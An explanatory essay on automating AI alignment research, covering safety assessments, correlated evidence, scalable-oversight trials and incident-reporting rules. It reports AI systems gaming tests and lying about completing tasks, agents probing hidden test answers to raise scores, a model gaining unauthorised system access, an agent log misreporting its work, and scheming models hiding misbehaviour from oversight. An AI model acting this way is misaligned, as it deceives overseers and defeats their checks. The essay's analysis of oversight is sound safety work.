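Developers would start with a model, Agent 0, that can write code, run experiments and look for faults in other models. They would first confirm that Agent 0 isn't scheming. Agent 0 and human researchers would then work on aligning the next model, Agent 1, and combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which in the paper is an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If that probability was high enough, the developers would deploy Agent 1, which would help to assess Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each model can do the research its successor requires if the successor is only slightly more capable.

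An overall safety assessment can be a formal argument, a risk report or one person's judgement. Whatever its form, it has to be calibrated, meaning that out of 100 models with an estimated 1% chance of scheming, about one is actually scheming.

At first, agents would run the experiments, while people chose the goals and weighed the evidence. Later, agents would invent the research methods and write most of the assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people at that stage to a funding body evaluating the results of a research grant.

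The plan could fail because Agent 0 was scheming and sabotaged the research. It could also fail because nobody found a way to align the next model, but then the developers would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on a third possibility, in which the developers mistakenly believe they have succeeded. Even a small risk of this adds up over many generations. If each assessment has an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a model, the chance of at least one such error in ten assessments is about 18%, and the wrongly cleared model would then help to assess its successor.

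### Judgements that people get wrong

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph even if they can't say exactly how. The worrying ones are hard-to-supervise tasks, such as strategy, that people systematically misjudge.

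Alignment research involves a lot of work that people cannot check, because nobody can safely observe what researchers are trying to establish. A developer can make a model more capable by training it, running it on a benchmark and trying again, but can't test whether it would do serious harm by giving it the opportunity. Researchers therefore use proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes. Someone then has to judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts the model's behaviour when the stakes are real.

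Suppose an agent reports that a new model answered truthfully in 98% of 5,000 test conversations. Anyone can check the count, but it is much harder to tell whether the model would be as truthful when a lie would help it avoid being shut down. The agent also made many smaller choices, such as which situations to include and how to score an evasive answer, and a reviewer might never look at most of them.

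If agents learn these judgements from people's ratings, they will learn people's mistakes as well, and the reviewers will tend to miss the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues call the resulting errors output-level failures. As evidence that models already produce unreliable work, they cite the developers' system cards. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures show a willingness to fake success, but they are weak evidence of undetected errors, because anyone who knows that a task is impossible also knows that a claim to have completed it is false. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

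### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to think AI will be worse. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher is unlikely to make, so a reviewer may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test can see the name. Future solutions may also depend on concepts that people can't follow.

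The amount of research matters too, because reviewers who receive 40 times as many papers have a fortieth of the time for each. Errors could also spread if agents start designing the metrics that other agents optimize for, because a flaw in a metric would affect every project that used it.

Bowkis and colleagues don't measure any of these effects, and some differences favour AI. Human researchers also want approval, from journals and employers. They usually publish only what worked, whereas an agent can keep a record of every failed attempt. Reviewers can also run an agent again with one detail changed, which they can't do with a colleague. So it is unclear whether AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research. Even if it contains no more, the error rate may still be too high for a developer deciding whether to release a powerful model.

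An AI-run safety check has already missed an important incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, relying on an AI agent's search to identify the relevant ones. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident.

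Readers of the July disclosure could not have seen this mistake, because everything it said about the three incidents could be right even if the list was incomplete. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but it would be more so if the four had been more varied. They all came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a search could find all four and still miss a different kind of incident.

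### Ten papers and one shared assumption

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level failure. They imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Together the papers look conclusive, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and the theory may be false.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10,240 new models are each assessed in ten papers, and half of the models are safe. A paper on a safe model is always favourable, and a paper on an unsafe one is favourable half the time. All 5,120 safe models get ten favourable papers. The number of unsafe models that still look safe halves with each paper, which leaves 5 after ten. Someone who sees ten favourable papers would therefore put the chance that the model is unsafe at 5 in 5,125,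 or about 0.1%.

Suppose that the ten papers share an assumption with a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, all ten papers are favourable whether the model is safe or not. In the 8,192 cases where the assumption is true, 4,096 safe models and 4 unsafe ones get ten favourable papers. In the other 2,048 cases, all the models get ten favourable papers, and 1,024 of them are unsafe. So 1,028 of the 6,148 models with ten favourable papers are unsafe, or about 17%.

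| Favourable papers | Chance the model is unsafe, if the papers are independent | Chance the model is unsafe, if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

A reviewer who ignored the doubt about the assumption would be off by only about four percentage points when judging one paper, but would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170 when combining ten papers that share the assumption. Each paper might state the assumption openly, and the reviewer could still make this mistake by overlooking that all of them could fail together.

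In general, if *q* is the chance that the assumption is false and *n* is the number of favourable papers, the chance that the model is unsafe is *u* ÷ (1 + *u*), where

*u* = *q* + (1 − *q*) ÷ 2ⁿ.

More papers shrink the last term but don't change *q*. Even with a million papers, the chance that the model is unsafe would stay at about 17%. One more paper that supported safety by 2 to 1 without using the assumption would lower it to about 9%. Testing the assumption itself, and reducing the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, would lower it to about 2%. An agent that can write a thousand papers in a week therefore adds very little unless some of those papers depend on different assumptions.

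The remedy is easy in this example because the shared assumption is known, but real research can have hidden ones. Agents may make the same mistakes because they share training data and internal weights, and human reviewers may share a bias that none of them recognises. Comparing papers in pairs can miss dependence that appears only in larger groups. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match, any two of the three results are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

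Bowkis and colleagues consider asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to trace, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice. They also mention Bayesian belief networks, a method from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on each other and helps with dependencies that somebody has thought of.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

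Some alignment research can already be automated. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment in which Anthropic gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. Researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

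The agents had a score to improve, called the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on true answers − weak teacher's accuracy).

For instance, if the weak teacher were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with the true answers, a student that reached 75% would score 0.75. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion.

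Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five more days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own isolated workspace but could post findings to a shared forum and copy the other agents' code.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The researchers were tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they chose methods partly by their scores on the test itself, and those methods might not work as well elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tried two of the ideas on checking mathematical answers and computer code, allowing only changes to settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code,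 because it depended on what the student model could do before training, and that model was much weaker at judging code.

The researchers also tried one of the top methods on a large model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. Despite a score of 0.78 on small models, it improved the result by only half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't get enough information out of the model, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

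The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On code, they wrote and ran tests, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Some worked out hidden test answers by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and comparing the scores. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

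The researchers could discover all this because the problem had true answers to score the methods against, and they could try the methods on new data. Wen and colleagues note that most alignment research lacks such a score, and they think the bottleneck is now designing good metrics for agents to pursue. But deciding whether a metric captures what people care about is one of the fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe. By automating the easily scored work, the experiment left people with more of the work that is hard to check.

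It also gives some evidence that copies of one model do correlated research. When the researchers didn't assign each of the nine copies its own direction, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own predictions. Assigning different directions largely fixed this and produced better scores, so people can reduce at least the visible part of the correlation with little effort.

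The researchers could still understand the agents' ideas, although a few seemed alien to them. They checked the solutions in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. They expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a follow-up closer to real safety work. Agents trained models to avoid ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy, while keeping the models' abilities. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The improved models also behaved more safely in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model over several turns of conversation. Success outside the original benchmarks makes it less likely that the agents had only learned to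 game them. But Petri is also a proxy for safety, and Anthropic acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

### A real safety assessment and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a current example of an overall safety assessment. One of its main sections covers misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The section makes eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

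The third claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Four claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and tests of the finished models. Each supporting claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they are independent. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the tests of the finished models would be less reliable, and so would any experience with earlier models that came from similar tests.

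The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This is a small step towards the plan, since a model is helping to judge the case that Anthropic's models are safe. Claude may catch errors that people missed, but its review shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the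 public evidence suggested.

Their doubt about the methods is the most serious of these criticisms. If Anthropic's methods would have rated even a more dangerous model "low", the rating is little evidence of safety, just as the ten papers are little evidence if their shared assumption is false. The reviewers' reason for agreeing with Anthropic also won't hold indefinitely. A model that can't do catastrophic harm is safe whatever its goals, but the plan requires each generation to be more capable than the one before. Eventually developers will need evidence about what a model would choose to do, and the reviewers found that evidence inadequate.

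Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight, and it is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says the company made no redactions and that its feedback changed none of the conclusions.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them.

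### Whether mistakes would surface in time

Science has progressed despite bad judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects many errors. But they argue that an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. By contrast, physicists could be wrong for decades about the ether, the invisible substance that most of them in the nineteenth century believed light travelled through, without serious harm. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

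So far, feedback after release has been useful. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR found several of the supporting claims weak but still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Learning from release is sensible when a model's worst likely failure is no worse than embarrassing or costly. If models improve in small steps, the first badly misaligned one may also cause a minor incident that warns developers about the next.

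How much this helps depends on the kind of misalignment. A model that is careless or breaks rules to finish a task will probably misbehave in small matters as well as large ones, so people will see examples. A scheming model might behave well until it could do serious harm and get away with it, so weeks without an incident would give developers very little evidence that it is safe. Bowkis and colleagues' claim that feedback would come too late is strong for scheming models but weaker for careless or rule-breaking ones.

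Even ordinary feedback can be slow. The fourth of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it in August, when it was already publishing its risk assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5. People can also disagree about warning signs. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risk from AI that automates research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

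A more hopeful possibility is that skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked. A model that learns to be careful and honest in mathematics and programming might also be careful and honest in safety research, where nobody can grade its work well. Bowkis and colleagues trace one version of this hope to a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about training on an ever wider range of tasks. They note that models write well, even though good writing has no precise criteria. This isn't evidence that skills carry over to tasks people judge badly, because people can usually recognise good writing, so models could have learned it directly from feedback.

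Developers could also train a model on a checkable task that closely resembles the one they care about. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would learn enough about honesty to design better ones. If the existing tests measure something else, such as how well a model recognises when it is being tested, it will learn about that instead.

Bowkis and colleagues cite a more ambitious approach from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Researchers could study how training on one kind of task affects behaviour on another until they understood it well enough to predict the result. They would then know whether a model's judgement was reliable on a task they couldn't check, without having to grade its work there. This would answer the objection about late feedback, since the prediction would come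 before anyone relied on the model. Nobody yet has a theory that good, and an error in it would affect every assessment that used it.

Wen and colleagues think a general way to supervise a strong model with a weak one would make it possible to automate research that has no clear score. Their experiment on this problem can't show that a method is general, because they needed the true answers to measure how well the strong model had done. People won't have those answers when they supervise a model more capable than any expert. Breaking such research into smaller questions, or having AI systems debate it, might make it easier to judge, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that current versions of these methods don't account for correlated evidence when they combine the results.

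Developers can at least test agents' judgement before depending on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after a model's training data ends, so the answer exists but the model hasn't seen it. This has the usual limitation of tasks with an answer key, but the results would come in days and wouldn't require deploying anything dangerous. For instance, an agent could read the small-scale results for the method that scored 0.78 and estimate the chance that it would help Claude Sonnet 4. A few hundred such questions would show whether the things an agent calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.

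## Experiments in helping people check AI answers

Until AI agents have shown that they can judge safety research, people will have to do much of the judging themselves. Researchers in scalable oversight mostly try to help them with more AI. The manager in the warehouse example could get several kinds of help:

- A second model could write a critique, pointing out that the lower fuel costs on page 9 are part of the saving from fewer van journeys on page 3. The manager would then have one specific claim to check instead of twelve pages.
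- Two models could debate, one arguing that the analysis is sound and the other that it isn't, and the manager would pick the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.
- A model could split the analysis into small questions, such as whether each saving matches the delivery records. This wouldn't expose the double counting unless one question asked whether any savings overlapped.
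- The software could display the delivery records and fuel bills behind each figure, with no explanation or verdict.

People can be very bad at checking AI answers without help. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, had 24 students compare answers from three AI models to ten problems about digital circuits. On seven of the problems no model matched the official solution, but students called a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgements. An AI model did the marking, so the exact figure may be off.

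### Critiques and debates

AI-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, according to earlier studies that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The AI critics also invented faults. One of them, CriticGPT, was better than individual people at finding flaws, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

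Debate had mixed results in 2024. Khan and colleagues found that it helped when the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Some of the benefit probably came from the debaters quoting the story, because debate helped less when the judge could read it too. A study led by Zachary Kenton used AI judges on a wider range of tasks and found smaller gains.

Newer trials tested debate on people who already had opinions. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half of them were sceptical of the mainstream scientific view. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to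 60.0%.

Debate can easily outperform an adviser that is wrong half the time, but people mostly use AI systems that are right more often. The trial's detailed results allow a fairer comparison. People ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser was right, and in 37% when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, which is better than with debate. A single adviser would lead to more right answers than debate whenever it was right more than about 70% of the time. But people would still accept 63% of its wrong answers, whereas only 30% of debates left them with a wrong answer. Debate may therefore be more useful for catching a good adviser's mistakes than for replacing it as a source of answers.

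*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial, with 507 participants. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, and each participant judged one question with two possible answers, before and after the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could have come from people changing their minds at random. With only about 90 people in that group, 57.6% isn't reliably better than guessing.

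Combining several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

AI judges gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation from puzzles where the judge could see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's verdicts and cut the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to confirm the explanation. Further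 rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique may give most of the benefit with less computation.

A critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs of their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They then limited critiques to at most 150 words. With this limit, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. The limit also stops a critic from properly explaining complicated faults, which are the ones people most need explained.

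### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

A well-known successful experiment from 2022 may have involved less checking than it seemed. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the transcripts. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This fits a simple strategy in which people answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

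A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone catching an error. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right on any set of questions. If the person answers those 40 and copies the model on the other 60, the team gets 40 + 42 = 82 right, but it accepts all 18 of the model's mistakes on those 60. With a superhuman model and a person who knew none of the answers, the team would score exactly what the model scored.

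The transcripts don't prove that people did this, because harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was also absent from the other test, which was about long stories that people had no time to read in full. They couldn't have known those answers, so the strategy doesn't explain any success there.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave each of 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them also got AI-written suggestions about what to look up. The participants then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online without AI.

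Final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting every AI answer would have given 75% accuracy. The participants did no better than that, though each had done about 16 hours of research.

The research also made them more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones, though the increase was smaller for the wrong ones. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

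Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. If the AI is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes 30% of its wrong answers without casting doubt on any right ones, then finding nothing wrong should raise a person's confidence from 75% to 81%. But a person who can't follow a surgery textbook would expose hardly any wrong answers, so their confidence should hardly rise. The suggestions didn't help people much in finding wrong answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

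These were simple forms of help, and Recchia and colleagues say their results provide little evidence about stronger ones. They recommend that the baseline in future trials be an adviser that chooses its own answer, instead of one that researchers force to be wrong half the time.

### Splitting a question into parts

Small checks are easier than large ones, but someone has to choose them and combine the results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied so widely that the combined verdict was unreliable.

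In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini break each question into about nine parts, answer them all, and pass to people the roughly one-fifth where its confidence was lowest. The model then combined the answers. The researchers tested this on questions where the model's confidence was low. Compared with people working alone on the whole question, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on questions that needed web searches, but fell by 42 points on graduate-level science. The test had only 122 questions, from eight sources, so a few answers could change any of these figures a lot.

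Accuracy didn't improve on questions about whether someone in a conversation was being deceptive. The model had split the topic of the conversation into smaller questions. For a conversation about gardening, it produced questions about gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered every question correctly and still missed the deception. This is a serious problem if the model under review also chooses the questions, because it can leave out the one that would expose its mistake, even by accident.

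### Source passages instead of explanations

In March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three aids for checking AI answers against a document. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. A third of the participants had the full article, a third had the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third had an AI-written explanation.

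| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The estimates follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the false positive rate differed threefold between people given passages and people given explanations. People given explanations also had more trust in the AI that produced the answers.

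The test was somewhat biased against explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify whatever answer it received. An AI that tried to check the answer might have misled people less.

Irons and colleagues consider passages a good compromise between speed and accuracy for simple answers. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people did best with the full text. Passages also led people to reject more right answers. If only five in every 100 answers were wrong, people with passages would catch about four of them but reject 15 right answers. People with explanations would catch two and reject two right answers. Passages are clearly better if a rejection means another minute with the article, but maybe not if it means redoing a week's work.

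*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from Google DeepMind, supports showing people passages. It had people check factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and compared nine kinds of AI help on the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident. Search results with quoted evidence raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other kind of help produced a reliable gain. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did much better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse than unaided people on the rest. Quoted evidence alone helped on the first group and did no harm on the second. Showing people full arguments for both verdicts, as in a one-round debate, made no difference.

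In the best arrangement, the AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and several people with evidence judged the rest by majority vote. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But once the checkers had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made them less accurate. A company that chose an aid based on one trial could find that it makes reviewers less accurate a few months later.

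Agents' records of their own work are closer to explanations than to the source material they can resemble. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked it to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log recorded three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but there were only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display. In these studies, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

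### Planting errors to measure how well people check

A company can test its reviewers with a planted-error audit. Someone inserts known errors into work under review without telling the reviewers where, then counts how many the reviewers catch.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, July 2026) tested whether experts would notice errors planted in an AI's scores. The AI system scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gave reasons. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored the videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and rated how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which gave them 26 usable planted errors. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones.

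Suppose reviewers did equally well on other work, and 5% of outputs were wrong. Out of 1,000 outputs:

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs (950) | 855 | 95 |
| Wrong outputs (50) | 28 | 22 |

More than half of the errors would get through. The share of wrong outputs would fall from 5% before review to 3.2% among those accepted. Only 19% of the flagged outputs would be wrong, so anyone checking them would mostly find good work and might start to take flags less seriously.

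A second reviewer who missed errors independently would reduce the 28 undetected errors to about 16. But reviewers with similar knowledge tend to miss the same things. For example, one of the biology videos put DNA replication at the wrong stage of the cell cycle. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it on their own, but the AI system flagged the mistake.

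The audit's main use is to estimate how many errors remain. If reviewers find 22 real errors and catch 44% of the planted ones, there were probably about 22 ÷ 0.44 = 50 real errors in total, so about 28 remain. This works only if planted errors are as hard to find as the model's own. If reviewers caught 20% of the model's own errors, they would find 10 of the 50. The company would calculate 10 ÷ 0.44, or about 23, and believe that reviewers had missed 13 errors when they had missed 40.

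Planted errors are probably easier to find than errors that survive training on human approval. Dong and colleagues excluded errors that reviewers couldn't have verified from the video, but reviewers still caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Auditors could make planted errors more realistic by taking work they know is correct and having a model insert errors that it has learned to hide from reviewers. A low catch rate on those errors would be a useful warning, but the model's ordinary errors might still be harder to find even if the catch rate were high.

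There are also reasons to be cautious about the 44%. It comes from only 26 errors in judgements of teaching quality, on which the experts often disagreed. One researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's comments.

### When nobody has the answer key

In most of these trials, the experimenters know more than the judges, so they can tell when the help fails. If 20 minutes of research doesn't enable a non-expert to catch GPT-4's errors in contract law, there is little reason to expect that it would enable a lawyer to catch the errors of a system with far more legal knowledge than any lawyer.

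A success is harder to interpret. Source passages help non-experts partly because they contain the answer in words non-experts can understand. A strategy paper written by a superhuman AI might depend on a pattern across thousands of documents, and a few paragraphs would not show whether that pattern was real. A critic that finds errors experts can recognise may also miss errors that no expert has described. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested debate and other oversight methods in games between AI systems of different strengths. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

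Most of the AI systems in the human trials also weren't trained against the people judging them. In Wen and colleagues' study, judges became less reliable after the model was trained on a stand-in for human judgement. An aid that helps people catch a model's mistakes before such training might likewise stop working afterwards. Kenton and colleagues did train models against a judge helped by a critic, but the judge was an AI. A trial with people would have to train the model on verdicts from people using the aid, then measure how many of its new errors they accepted.

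Researchers could use mathematics to test these aids on work they couldn't mark themselves. Mathematicians could judge new AI-written proofs with the help of a critique, a debate or the relevant passages from earlier papers, and record their verdicts before anyone tried to check the proofs in Lean. A proof that passed would count as right, but one that failed would need more work, because the fault might lie in the translation into Lean rather than in the argument. This would give the researchers at least a partial answer key, though they would still have to guess how the results applied to a strategy paper.

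## What incident-reporting rules would and would not record

In most of these experiments, someone knew the right answer and could count the mistakes. Governments have to learn about AI failures in other ways, so far mainly by making companies report incidents. The European Union and California already have such rules, and New York's start on 1 January 2027.

Suppose a company sells planning advice written by an AI model and replaces version 1 from the first worked example with version 2. The share of plans that are wrong rises by five percentage points, but users rate the advice higher. If customers buy a million plans a year and act on every plan they accept, they will act on 315,000 wrong plans instead of 160,000. At an average loss of $10,000 each, the update costs them an extra $1.55 billion a year. Nobody can trace any single loss to the update, because prices, competitors and luck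 affect every result.

An incident-reporting rule would record harm from AI work that people approved but could not check only if the rule lists that kind of harm, someone connects the harm to the AI, and that person knows enough to file a report.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists them as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

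Only harm to property could cover the planning advice, and even that is doubtful. A loss of $10,000 may not be serious for a chain of shops, and lost profit may not be harm to property. The company's customers could argue that the update was the malfunction and that their losses should be counted together, but the company would reply that 155,000 bad plans are not one incident.

Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical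 infrastructure.

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which means a breach of EU law that protects individuals, with effects in several countries. Small losses spread over many customers don't qualify without such a breach, and giving worse advice than last month isn't in itself illegal.

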